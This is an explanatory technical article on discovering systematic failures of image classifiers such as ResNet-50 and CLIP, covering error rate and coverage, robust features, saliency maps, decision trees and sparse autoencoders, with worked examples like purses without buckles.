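# Finding systematic failures of image classifiers with saliency maps, decision trees and human judgement

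## What systematic failures are and how the search for them proceeds

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "purse" or "monastery". Developers usually measure its quality by accuracy, the share of test pictures it classifies correctly. A classifier can have high accuracy and still fail repeatedly on one recognisable kind of picture, which engineers call a systematic failure. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes an example in a standard ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer neural network, trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The network fails to recognise purses more often when no buckle is visible. Its error rate is about 42% on such pictures and 31% on purses in general. The paper's search method is called Barlow,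 after the perceptual psychologist Horace Barlow.

Average accuracy would not have revealed the purse problem. ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so purses make up about a thousandth of the pictures. Even if the network had misclassified every purse, its overall accuracy would have dropped by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

In other settings the hidden group consists of people. *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) gives the example of a medical diagnostic system with 95% accuracy whose errors fall mostly on an under-represented population. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 patients, such a system would make 50 errors. If 40 of them fell in a group of 80 patients, it would misdiagnose half of that group and about 1% of everyone else. Singla and colleagues cite similar gaps in commercial products. An emotion detector systematically failed on young children,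 and gender classifiers had significantly higher error rates for women with darker skin.

### Error rate and error coverage

The search is for groups of pictures with too many errors in them, so it needs a measure of "too many". Call the whole set of pictures under examination S, and any group that a rule or an algorithm picks out of it a cluster, C. Singla and colleagues work with these quantities:

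- Error rate: ER(C) = misclassified images in C ÷ all images in C
- Error coverage: EC(C) = misclassified images in C ÷ misclassified images in S
- Base error rate: BER = ER(S), the error rate of the whole set treated as one cluster

Suppose S contains 500 images and the classifier gets 100 of them wrong, so the base error rate is 0.2. A rule then splits S in two.

| | Images | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
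|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cluster | 110 | 50 | 0.455 | 0.5 |
| Larger cluster | 390 | 50 | 0.128 | 0.5 |
| Whole set | 500 | 100 | 0.2 | 1 |

The smaller cluster has 22% of the images but half of the errors, so an engineer would want to know what its images have in common.

Neither measure is enough alone. A cluster made of a single misclassified picture has a perfect error rate of 1, but it covers only 1% of the errors and nobody would redesign anything because of it. The whole set has a coverage of 1 and tells the engineer nothing new. A simple identity connects the two measures:

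ER(C) ÷ BER = EC(C) ÷ (size of C ÷ size of S)

For the smaller cluster, both sides equal about 2.27. A cluster with twice the error rate of the whole set contains twice its proportional share of the errors, so at a given error rate a cluster must be larger to contain more errors.

A failure mode is a cluster that someone can describe and on which the classifier errs clearly more often than on S. There is no agreed threshold for "clearly", and Singla and colleagues leave it adjustable. Many researchers call a cluster a "slice", and their baselines can differ too. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a paper on medical images, compares images of one class that have some attribute with images of the same class that lack it. The smaller cluster above looks worse under that definition, because its error rate is 2.3 times the base rate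 but 3.5 times the rate of the remaining images. Readers comparing results across papers therefore have to check which ratio each paper uses.

The base error rate also depends on the choice of S. Barlow examines one class at a time, so the 31% base error rate is for purses alone and does not cover the other 999 classes.

### Spurious, core and overemphasized features

Describing a cluster requires properties of its images, and a neural network computes many of these when it classifies an image. Each unit in the network's successive layers outputs a number, and the last layer before the class scores summarizes the image as a list of these numbers, called features. A feature may be high for images with buckles and low for most others, and people then loosely call the buckle itself the feature.

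A core feature is a visual attribute that is part of the object the class names, such as the handle of a pitcher. A spurious feature often appears with the object but is not part of it. Singla and colleagues give the example of food, which often appears on plates, though a classifier should also recognise an empty plate. They found similar problems with the greenery around monasteries and the collars of Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog.

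A spurious feature can cause errors when it is present or when it is missing. ResNet-50 misclassifies monasteries more often when the image has no greenery, and maillots (a kind of swimsuit) more often when the image contains water. Researchers also build test sets with a known spurious feature to check whether a search method finds it. In Waterbirds, one of the benchmarks in *CB-SLICE* (2026), the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and the background usually matches the bird. The expected failures are land birds on water backgrounds and water birds on land backgrounds.

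The buckle differs from both of these cases. It is a real part of many purses, so a classifier may legitimately use it, but plenty of purses have none. Singla and colleagues call a feature overemphasized when it is a real part of the object but the classifier relies on it so heavily that it disregards other relevant evidence and fails when the feature is missing. They also give the example of the measurement markings on a syringe. The fix they suggest depends on the kind of failure. For the monasteries they suggest adding photographs with more varied backgrounds, and for the purses they suggest masking the buckle in the training pictures, which would push the network to learn from the rest of the purse.

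Sorting features this way is harder than the definitions suggest. Singla and colleagues define an overemphasized feature as one causally related to the class and give the buckle as an example, but later in the same paper they describe it as "correlated, not causal". The later remark may be about the evidence, since the analysis showed that missing buckles and errors go together but did not test whether removing a buckle produces an error. Even on that reading, counting errors cannot settle whether buckles belong to purses, which is a judgement about purses, or whether this network depends on them, which takes an experiment.

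### From fault trees to crowd workers

Singla and colleagues say that fault tree analysis, a safety engineering technique, inspired Barlow. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* dates the technique to 1962, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and names the Minuteman missile as its first successful application. The analyst begins with an event that must not happen and works backward to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's guide to the subject, calls this procedure deductive. The analyst joins the causes with logic gates, using an OR gate if any one cause would bring about the next event by itself and an AND gate if several must occur together. In Boeing's example, an aircraft veers off the runway on landing because a failed antiskid unit coincides with a slippery surface and a severe crosswind. Given failure rates for the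 parts, the analyst can then calculate how likely the unwanted event is.

An engineer can draw such a tree because someone designed the aircraft and knows what each part does. Nobody has a parts list for a trained neural network, so Barlow uses a decision tree, which an algorithm grows from data. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on features, such as whether the buckle feature is below some threshold. The answers for each image determine which of the final groups, called leaves, it ends up in. The chain of tests leading to a leaf is called its path. To predict errors, the algorithm picks tests that separate misclassified images from correctly classified ones as well as it can.

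A path in a decision tree works rather like an AND gate in a fault tree. Singla and colleagues imagine a path for traffic lights, where the error rate is 20% higher when the weather is rainy and the light is low. But a path shows only that errors were common under certain conditions, whereas an AND gate represents a causal claim that an engineer can defend from the design.

The more direct predecessor is Pandora, a system Nushi and colleagues presented in 2018. They wanted to explain the failures of a program that writes captions for photographs, and they reused data from *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016). For that study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, had judged whether the captions for 1,000 photographs were satisfactory. They had also corrected the program's list of words for the objects and activities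 in each photograph, adding what it had missed and removing what was not there. After a majority vote, the presence or absence of each word became a feature.

Nushi and colleagues grouped the photographs into 30 clusters by topic and grew a separate decision tree for each. People were satisfied with 58% of the captions overall, but with 80% in a baseball cluster and 59% in a kitchen cluster. One leaf of the kitchen tree contained many failures where someone was standing. Inspection showed that people found "standing" too vague and wanted the caption to say that the person was cooking. The separate trees correctly predicted whether people would accept a caption 76% of the time, compared with 60% for a single tree for all the photographs. This improvement is a good reason to study failures topic by topic, as Barlow later did class by class. Because a tree tends to leave out features that are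 correlated with those it has already used, Pandora also ranked all features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about failure.

Collecting attributes from people cost $1,850 for the full set of tasks on the 1,000 photographs, including $450 for correcting the lists of objects and activities. At that rate of 45 cents a picture, correcting the lists for the roughly 1,300 training images of one ImageNet class would cost $585, and doing so for all 1,000 classes would cost nearly $600,000.

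The larger worry is that the workers would leave out details that matter, because they were told to list only words worth mentioning in a caption, and hardly anyone would caption a photograph as a purse without a buckle. Singla and colleagues note more generally that the attributes a trained network responds to can be very different from those people notice. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) adds that Pandora depends on its clustering algorithm to find meaningful groups, and argues that user reports are better suited to failures that do not occur in the training or test set. Like Pandora, Barlow cannot find errors on pictures it never receives.

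One of Pandora's results had already weakened the case for crowd-supplied attributes. Nushi and colleagues repeated the analysis with the program's uncorrected word lists, and the resulting trees predicted failure at least as well. Even the mistaken words were informative. The program detected a cat in 20% of the photographs when only 3.8% contained one, so "cat" was a useful sign of confusion. People still had to judge the captions, whereas a classifier's answers can be checked against the labels already in the dataset.

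Barlow uses unit activations as features instead of words. They usually come from a separate robust model, meaning a network trained to keep its answer under small worst-case changes to the image. Extracting these features requires no labelling by hand, but they have no names. The buckle feature, for example, is identified only as number 1456, and someone has to work out what it responds to. To help with this, Barlow provides saliency maps, or heatmaps, which are laid over an image to mark the regions tied most strongly to a class score or, as here, to one feature. The annotator, who may be a paid crowd worker or an engineer, sees the six images with the highest values for the feature, their saliency maps, and versions of the images altered to raise the feature's value further.

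This takes much less human work, because people examine a handful of features instead of describing every image. It also introduces a new kind of mistake, because people have to interpret what each feature means. They could be wrong that feature 1456 means "buckle", for example. A crowd worker's description, such as "standing", didn't need this interpretation because it was already in words.

### The order of work

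In outline, a search of this kind goes as follows.

1. Choose the images. An engineer might take every picture labelled "purse", to learn which purses the classifier misses, or every picture that it called a purse, to learn what it mistakes for one.
2. Extract the features by running each image through a network and recording the activations.
3. Grow a small decision tree that separates errors from correct answers, and pick out the paths with high error rates and substantial coverage.
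4. Inspect the features on those paths with saliency maps and example images, and put a name to each.
5. Judge whether each named attribute is spurious, core or overemphasized.
6. Test the conclusion, for example on new pictures with and without the attribute.
7. Repair the model or its training data, then measure the errors again.

Some methods depart from this order and cluster the saliency maps of misclassified images directly.

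A computer extracts the features and grows the tree once someone has chosen the settings. Choosing the images takes a person who knows what the classifier is for and which errors matter. In Barlow, people also name and judge the features, and Singla and colleagues explicitly leave the type of failure and the remedy to human expertise. For testing, a computer can count the errors on new pictures, but a person has to decide which pictures would prove the conclusion wrong.

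The tree can be useful without predicting individual errors. In the 500-image example, most images in the worse cluster are classified correctly, so a tree used as a predictor would never flag a failure, but that cluster is still the right place to look for failures. Misnaming a feature does more damage, because an engineer who thinks a feature responds to greenery when it responds to open sky will collect the wrong photographs of monasteries.

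## Choosing images and features, and drawing the saliency maps

### True label or predicted label

Singla and colleagues group the images for each class in two ways. For the class "goldfish", the label grouping contains the images whose true label is goldfish, so all its errors are false negatives, or missed goldfish. The prediction grouping contains the images that the classifier labels as goldfish, so all its errors are false positives, or other things mistaken for goldfish.

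Every error belongs to one label grouping and one prediction grouping. If the classifier calls a goldfish an anemone fish, the image counts as an error in the label grouping for goldfish and in the prediction grouping for anemone fish. The choice of which grouping to examine depends on which mistake is more serious. The developers of a self-driving car would probably start with the pedestrians it missed. Engineers can also define other groupings, such as images from two classes that the network often confuses.

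The purse result comes from grouping images by label, while the Rhodesian ridgeback result comes from grouping them by prediction and is harder to interpret. When the network predicts "Rhodesian ridgeback", it is wrong 21% of the time overall and 32% of the time when the collar feature is low. Singla and colleagues treat the collar as a spurious correlation, but the same numbers would appear if ridgebacks in ImageNet wore collars more often than the dogs misclassified as ridgebacks, whether or not collars affected the predictions. If anything, a network that relied heavily on collars should misclassify other breeds with collars as ridgebacks, which would narrow the gap between the two error rates.

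Label groupings also produced more failure modes. Singla and colleagues compared the two kinds of grouping across all 1,000 classes, allowing one split on a single feature per grouping. They looked for a cluster that had an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the base rate and contained more than 20% of the errors. For the standard ResNet-50, they found one in 60% of the label groupings and 21% of the prediction groupings. One likely reason is that missed purses are all purses, whereas false alarms come from many other classes and may have little in common.

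These analyses used ImageNet's training set, which has about 1,300 images per class. The validation set, which developers keep aside for testing, has only 50 per class. At an error rate of 31%, 1,300 purse images give about 400 errors, while 50 give about 15. With so few errors, at least one feature among thousands would probably separate them from the correct answers by chance.

The drawback is that the network was trained on these same images. It probably classifies more of them correctly than it would new ones, and the remaining errors may not be typical. For example, mislabelled photographs could make up a larger share of the errors. Singla and colleagues accept that another set of images could yield different failure modes. A developer with thousands of new labelled images would do better to use those.

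### Features from a robust model

Barlow takes its features from a robust ResNet-50, which gives 2,048 of them for each image. What makes the network robust is its training objective:

min over θ of E[ max ℓ(h_θ(x′), y) ], where the max runs over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 3

Here x is a training image with label y, h_θ is the network with weights θ, ℓ is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over training images. The inner part searches near x for the altered image x′ with the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to make this highest loss small on average.

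The number 3 is an l2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input for ResNet-50, has 150,528 such values. If the values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 3 spread evenly changes each one by less than 0.008, or about two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which nobody would notice.

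It is not obvious that this training should make single units easier to read. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) supplied much of the evidence in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They altered a photograph step by step until its last-layer features nearly matched those of a different photograph. With a robust network, the altered picture came to resemble the second photograph. With a standard network, it still looked like the first, which shows that a standard network's features can change almost entirely for reasons no person can see.

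They then altered photographs or random noise to raise the value of one unit at a time. With a standard network, the result often looked much like the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out, whereas a robust network produced recognisable attributes. Each unit of the robust network produced the same attribute from different starting images, and that attribute also appeared in the test photographs for which the unit's value was highest. Engstrom and colleagues' explanation is that robust training discourages the network from reacting to tiny pixel changes, which people don't react to either, and so pushes it toward attributes that people can see.

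Researchers can get clearer pictures from standard networks by adding constraints, such as random shifts and rotations, when generating them. Engstrom and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the constraints.

For Barlow, Singla and colleagues compared robust and standard features only by eye. They took the five classes on which the standard network failed most and visualised each class's most important feature from a robust network and from a standard one. They judged the robust features significantly easier to interpret, but didn't test this with other people. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of work on robust networks, says that the field's claims that these networks match human perception also rest mostly on visualisations, and that verifying them would take extensive experiments with people.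 Robust features tend to be easier to interpret, but Barlow's evidence doesn't show by how much.

Robust networks are also less accurate. In Singla and colleagues' tables, the standard ResNet-50 misclassifies 73% of purses if it is robust and 31% if it is not. Barlow therefore takes its descriptions of purses from a network that usually fails to recognise them. The descriptions can still be useful, because a unit can respond reliably to buckles even if the network puts purses in the wrong class.

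### Features of the data, not of the inspected network

Singla and colleagues say that features taken from a second network can be considered attributes of the data, and are not necessarily part of what the inspected network uses. For example, "ResNet-50 misses more purses when feature 1456 is low" describes the photographs and ResNet-50's answers, but ResNet-50 itself may have no unit for buckles.

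Barlow needs only predictions from the classifier it inspects, so it could work on a commercial service whose internals are secret. It also lets an engineer describe the failures of two classifiers with the same list of features. Singla and colleagues did this for the standard and the robust ResNet-50, each time using the one feature that a single decision-tree split selected.

| True label | Feature for the standard network | Feature for the robust network |
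|---|---|---|
| Purse | Buckle | Strings |
| Tiger cat | Close-up face | Green background |

The photographs and the list of features were the same in both columns, so the differences must come from the classifiers' errors. The results therefore provide information about the inspected network, but only through its errors.

However, Barlow can only find failures that the robust network's features can represent. Suppose a standard classifier fails on photographs with a faint compression pattern. Robust training discourages a network from using such details, so perhaps none of the 2,048 features would separate the failures from the successes. If an engineer finds no failure mode in a class, the errors may still be systematic.

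### Three views of one feature

The first view shows the six images with the highest values for the feature, but these don't always show what the feature responds to. In one of Singla and colleagues' examples, the photographs contain sky, water and ground, and the feature could be responding to any of these.

The saliency map, which crowd workers most often chose as the most useful view, adds a location. ResNet-50 computes each last-layer feature by averaging a 7 by 7 grid of values, one for each part of the image. The grid is known as a feature map and the averaging as global average pooling. To draw the saliency map, Barlow does the following:

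1. It takes the unit's feature map from just before the averaging.
2. It rescales the values so that they run from 0 to 1.
3. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image and lays it on top.

In the ambiguous photographs, the maps highlighted the ground, which ruled out sky and water.

The saliency map shows where in the image a feature responded, which the averaging removed. The single split for purses sends an image to the worse cluster if feature 1456 is below 0.3641. An image can reach 0.3641 with a response of about 17.8 in one cell of the grid and zero in the other 48, as a small buckle might produce, or with a weak response of 0.36 in every cell. The two images would have the same feature value but very different saliency maps.

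Each grid cell corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square, so a map can show which part of a purse has the buckle but can't trace the buckle's outline. Also, if the rescaling treats each image separately, the brightest spot is equally bright whether the feature responded strongly or hardly at all. This matters little for the six images with the highest values, but it could seriously mislead someone who drew the same maps for failures in which the feature's value is low.

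Even when a saliency map locates a feature well, what the feature detects can remain unclear. For another feature, the highest-scoring images show monkeys, and the saliency maps highlight the body in one image, the tail in the next and the face in a third. Singla and colleagues resolve this with the third view, the feature attack, which uses the method that Engstrom and colleagues had applied to single units. It starts from each photograph and repeatedly makes the small change to the pixels that would raise the feature's value fastest, a procedure called gradient ascent. Barlow uses 500 iterations, a step size of 1 and a limit of 500 on the total change.

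The altered monkey pictures had exaggerated limbs and tails, so Singla and colleagues concluded that the feature responds to these body parts. However, the background was green, so the feature may also respond to that color.

A limit of 500 is much larger than the distance of 3 used in training. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two images of this size can be at most about 388 apart, so the limit would exclude nothing. The attack is meant to change the picture visibly, and the result is tied to the original photograph because the process starts there.

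Some evidence suggests that such images are less artificial for robust networks. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) compared the values that units reach on synthetic images with those they reach on ordinary ones. The two ranges were closer in a robust ResNet-50 than in a non-robust network, and for some units an ordinary photograph produced a slightly higher value than the synthetic image did. But the paper also shows that robustness doesn't protect against tampering. The researchers modified a robust ResNet-50 so that the synthetic images for all the units in one layer looked nearly identical. Sabotage isn't a concern for an engineer whose network hasn't been tampered with, but the result shows that these images can look convincing without reflecting how a unit behaves on real photographs.

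### Maps of a class score

Barlow's map shows where one feature is strong. Most well-known saliency methods instead show which regions count towards the score of a class. Barlow adapted its map from one of these, class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It applies to networks that, like ResNet-50, compute class scores directly from averaged feature maps. The map for class c is

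M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_kc A_k(i, j)

where A_k(i, j) is the value of unit k at position (i, j) and w_kc is the weight of that unit in the score for class c. Summing the map over all positions gives the class score, apart from constants. Barlow's map is just A_k for a single unit, with no class weight.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part. A feature map would be the same for every class.

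Networks with a different final structure need rebuilding and retraining before CAM will work. For VGG-16, another common network, this raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%, according to Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. Their method avoids the problem by calculating the weights from gradients, which measure how much the class score y_c would change if a value in the feature map changed slightly:

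α_kc = average over (i, j) of ∂y_c ÷ ∂A_k(i, j)

Grad-CAM map = ReLU( Σ_k α_kc A_k )

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the map keeps only regions that raise the score. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" highlights only the cat, and the map for "boxer" highlights only the dog. The maps are coarse (a 14 by 14 grid for VGG-16).

Selvaraju and colleagues point out that y_c need not be a class score. If an engineer applies Grad-CAM to one last-layer feature of ResNet-50, the weights of all the other feature maps are zero, because that feature is the average of its own map. After rescaling, the result is exactly Barlow's saliency map, so the two methods differ only in the quantity they are applied to.

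Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives finer maps. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the class score and distribute it backward through the network until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. The total must stay the same from layer to layer. A neuron k with relevance R_k passes this amount to each neuron i that feeds into it:

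R_i←k = R_k × (a_i w_ik) ÷ Σ_h (a_h w_hk)

Here a_i is the output of neuron i and w_ik is the weight of its connection to neuron k. Each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution, and its total relevance is the sum of the amounts it receives from different neurons.

As an example, suppose an image has two pixels with values 1 and 2, which feed into two neurons. Neuron A has weights 1 and 1, so its output is 1 + 2 = 3. Neuron B has weights 2 and −0.5, so its output is 2 − 1 = 1. The class score is the sum of the two outputs, 3 + 1 = 4, so A has a relevance of 3 and B has a relevance of 1.

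| | To pixel 1 | To pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From A | 3 × 1 ÷ 3 = 1 | 3 × 2 ÷ 3 = 2 |
| From B | 1 × 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 1 × (−1) ÷ 1 = −1 |
| Relevance | 3 | 1 |

The relevances still add up to 4. The second pixel is brighter, but it has less relevance because it reduced the output of B.

This rule becomes unstable when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes several more stable variants. One of them, LRP-γ, favours positive contributions by multiplying every positive weight by 1 + γ. With γ = 1, B's first weight counts as 4 instead of 2, and B passes on 1.33 and −0.33 instead of 2 and −1.

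LRP is also fast. For ResNet-50, Samek and colleagues produced 189 maps a second with LRP but only 4 a second with occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls. The difference matters a good deal when mapping every image in a dataset, but little when mapping the six images of a Barlow feature.

A map of the class score can't highlight something that is missing, which limits its use for many systematic failures. If ResNet-50 fails on a purse because there is no buckle, the map may highlight the strap or the table, but nothing in it indicates that a buckle is missing. Most of the failures Barlow finds involve missing attributes. In 43 of the 44 failure modes that Singla and colleagues list in their appendix, errors increase when a feature is weak; the exception is the water in the maillot photographs. Barlow therefore draws maps for images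 in which the feature is strong, so that people can learn what it means, and uses the decision tree to find images in which it is weak.

Class-score maps come from the inspected network and concern its answer to a particular image, so if they are faithful to the network's workings, they can show which visible regions contributed to a mistake. Barlow's maps can't show this because they come from the robust network.

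### Readable features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers now have another way to obtain readable features, and it doesn't need a robust network. A single unit in a standard network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's outputs as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Its training minimises

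‖SAE(z) − z‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where z is the layer's original output, SAE(z) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and h is the long list of features. The first term penalises loss of information. The second penalises large or numerous nonzero features, and λ sets the balance between the two. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the technique to vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them together. It trains the autoencoder on the outputs for randomly chosen patches.

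*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) used such features to predict classification failures in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. The researchers' autoencoder produces 49,152 features, and they keep the 300 strongest for each image. A second small network then predicts whether CLIP's answer is correct. The failures include ordinary mistakes and mistakes on images that the researchers had blurred, distorted or deliberately altered to cause errors.

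On ImageNet, the system ranked a random error as riskier than a random correct answer about 81% of the time, compared with 78% for the best competing method. Without the autoencoder, the figure fell to 65%, so the sparse features help to predict failures.

It is less clear whether they help people describe failures. Ma and colleagues took the 5% of features with the highest average activation and checked whether the ten strongest images for each shared a concept belonging to one class. Only 25.5% of these features passed. A sparse autoencoder trained without information about failures did worse, at 18.6%. The test is also a poor match for Barlow's purpose, because a feature for greenery or water that was strong in photographs of many classes might fail it and still be what an engineer needs.

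The error analysis in *FailSAE* is similarly general. Of the 1,000 features most often active on correctly classified images, 703 were specific to a class, compared with 586 for ordinary mistakes. This suggests that CLIP represents the object less distinctly when it gets an image wrong, but the difference doesn't identify a describable group of images, such as purses without buckles. *FailSAE* is therefore better evidence for predicting individual errors than for finding failure modes.

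Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, come closer to finding them. They use cross-layer transcoders, which learn sparse features that reproduce part of each layer's computation in a vision transformer, and weights that link earlier features to later ones. To interpret a feature, they look at the images that activate it most and overlay a map of its activation on them, much like the first two views in Barlow.

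To find spurious features, they start from a later feature that strongly affects a class's score, then look for earlier features that are strongly linked to it but rarely active on images of that class. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, they found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had found by other means.

Because these features come from the inspected network, Chen and colleagues could test whether the network depends on them, which Barlow's borrowed features don't allow. For each of 50 classes, they replaced the ten most important features with average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing randomly chosen features did not reduce it.

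The search doesn't use the classifier's errors. It suggests that graffiti may make the network more likely to predict "freight car", but an engineer would still have to check the prediction grouping for that class to find out how many false alarms result. Chen and colleagues illustrate the search with only two classes, and people still have to look at the images to name each feature.

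## Building the decision tree and reading its high-error paths

Once every image has its 2,048 feature values, the search for failure modes needs only the classifier's answers and the correct labels. Singla and colleagues set it out in their appendix as Algorithm 1. An engineer supplies a group of images, such as all the ImageNet photographs labelled "purse", and the algorithm takes these steps:

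1. Compute the group's base error rate (BER), and mark each image 1 if the classifier got it wrong and 0 if it got it right.
2. Rank the features by their mutual information with this mark, and keep the top 20.
3. Train a decision tree on those 20 features to separate the 1s from the 0s.
4. Return every leaf whose error rate is above BER + δ and whose error coverage is above τ.

Singla and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and τ to 0.2, the same thresholds they used when comparing label and prediction groupings. Every misclassified image is marked 1, whichever wrong class the classifier predicted. A purse classified as a backpack and one classified as a wallet both get a 1, so a single leaf can contain several different confusions.

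### Ranking the features

Mutual information is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a share p of the images are errors, the entropy of the error mark E is

H(E) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when half the images are errors, and zero when all or none of them are. The mutual information between E and a feature f is

I(E; f) = H(E) − H(E | f)

where H(E | f) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows the value of f. A feature unrelated to the errors scores zero. Unlike a correlation coefficient, mutual information also picks up a feature for which errors are common at both very low and very high values.

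The ranking considers each feature alone, so it can miss one that matters only in combination with another. Suppose an engineer pools 400 photographs from Waterbirds, 100 for each combination of bird and background, and the classifier misclassifies 40% of birds on the wrong background and 5% on the right one. It then misclassifies 45 of the 200 birds on water and 45 of the 200 on land, so a feature for water has no mutual information with the errors. Among the land birds alone, it misclassifies 40 of 100 on water and 5 of 100 on land, so the same feature would rank near the top. This is another reason to search one class at a time.

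The decision tree then uses only the 20 remaining features. Singla and colleagues limit its depth to at most 3, so no path has more than three tests, because people can keep only a few conditions in mind at once. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves and seven tests, so an annotator has to interpret at most seven features per class. A shallow tree also leaves more images in each leaf. Eight leaves divide 1,300 images into groups of about 160 on average, whereas the 64 leaves of a tree of depth 6 would have about 20 images each, too few for a reliable error rate.

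Domino, a software library for finding slices, includes a version of Barlow that differs from this procedure in ways that are easy to overlook. By default it keeps 128 features instead of 20, and a comment in the code marks that number as unconfirmed. It ranks the leaves by importance without applying δ or τ, so the list includes leaves with below-average error rates. It also grows a single tree from all the images it receives, so a user who wants a separate tree for each class has to divide the images beforehand.

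### The purse split in counts

Singla and colleagues report the purse result as rates. These rates match a class of 1,300 photographs to four decimal places, so the counts below are calculated from that size.

| | Images | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1456 below 0.3641 | 615 | 257 | 0.4179 | 0.6409 |
| Feature 1456 at or above 0.3641 | 685 | 144 | 0.2102 | 0.3591 |
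| All purses | 1,300 | 401 | 0.3085 | 1 |

To find such a split, a tree-growing program sorts the images by a feature and tries a threshold in each gap between neighbouring values. It does this for every feature and keeps the split with the highest information gain, which is the mutual information between the error mark and the yes-or-no answer to the test. For the purses, the gain is

H(0.3085) − (615 ÷ 1,300) × H(0.4179) − (685 ÷ 1,300) × H(0.2102)

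or 0.891 − 0.464 − 0.391, which comes to about 0.037 bits before rounding.

That removes only 4% of the uncertainty about whether ResNet-50 will misclassify a purse, even though the error rate is twice as high in the lower group as in the upper group.

The threshold of 0.3641 is the value that best separates errors from correct answers, and it need not separate purses with buckles from purses without. The leaf contains nearly half of all the purses, and some of the 615 images may show a small or partly hidden buckle, so "no buckle" at best describes most of them.

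### Scoring a leaf

Engineers usually judge an error predictor by precision, the share of its predicted errors that are real, and recall, the share of real errors that it catches. An ordinary decision tree predicts whatever is most common in each leaf. Correct answers outnumber errors in both purse groups (358 to 257 in the lower one), so the tree never predicts an error, as in the earlier 500-image example. Recall is therefore zero, and precision is strictly undefined but counts as zero by convention. The split that revealed the missing buckles thus scores zero on both measures.

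Singla and colleagues therefore use the average leaf error rate (ALER), which doesn't require the tree to make predictions:

ALER = Σ_l EC(l) × ER(l)

The sum runs over all the leaves l and weights each leaf's error rate by its share of the errors. ALER is therefore the average error rate of the leaf containing a randomly chosen error. For the purses, it is 0.6409 × 0.4179 + 0.3591 × 0.2102 = 0.3433, compared with a base rate of 0.3085. Each leaf's term, ER × EC, is its importance value, which is 0.268 for the lower purse leaf and 0.075 for the upper leaf.

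Another solution is to give the errors more weight. Domino's version weights each error by the ratio of correct answers to errors, which is 899 ÷ 401, or 2.24, for the purses. The 257 errors in the lower group then outweigh the 358 correct answers, so the tree predicts "error" there. In general, the tree now predicts "error" in any leaf whose error rate is above the base rate. For a single split, precision and recall are then the error rate and error coverage of the worse leaf. The drawback is that the tree predicts "error" even in a leaf whose error rate is barely above the base rate.

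Four of the published single-split rules for the standard ResNet-50 show how much high-error leaves can differ. All four come from label groupings, and the image and error counts again assume 1,300 photographs per class.

| Class and rule | Images in leaf | Errors in leaf | Errors elsewhere | BER | ER | EC | Importance | ALER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purse, buckle feature low | 615 | 257 | 144 | 0.309 | 0.418 | 0.641 | 0.268 | 0.343 |
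| Tiger cat, close-up face feature low | 329 | 288 | 358 | 0.497 | 0.875 | 0.446 | 0.390 | 0.595 |
| Baseball, stitching feature low | 445 | 135 | 4 | 0.107 | 0.303 | 0.971 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| Maillot, water feature high | 546 | 413 | 444 | 0.659 | 0.756 | 0.482 | 0.365 | 0.670 |

The tiger cat leaf contains a quarter of the class's images, and ResNet-50 gets seven out of eight of them wrong. But fixing this failure mode would still leave more than half of the class's errors, because they fall outside the leaf. The baseball leaf has an error rate of only 30%, but it contains all but four of the class's errors, and the network almost never fails when the stitching feature is high. An engineer who wanted to know when the network is safe to use would probably find the baseball rule more useful, even though its leaf has a much lower error rate.

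The maillot rule would not pass Algorithm 1, because its error rate is 9.72 points above the base rate, just short of δ. It is the only one of the 44 rules listed in the appendix that fails. Its importance is still higher than that of the purse or baseball leaf, because ResNet-50 misclassifies two thirds of all maillots, so any large group of them will have a high error rate. Importance is a reasonable way to rank the leaves of one tree but a poor way to compare classes, for which the difference ALER − BER is better. This difference is 0.188 for the baseballs, 0.098 for the tiger cats, 0.035 for the purses and 0.010 for the maillots.

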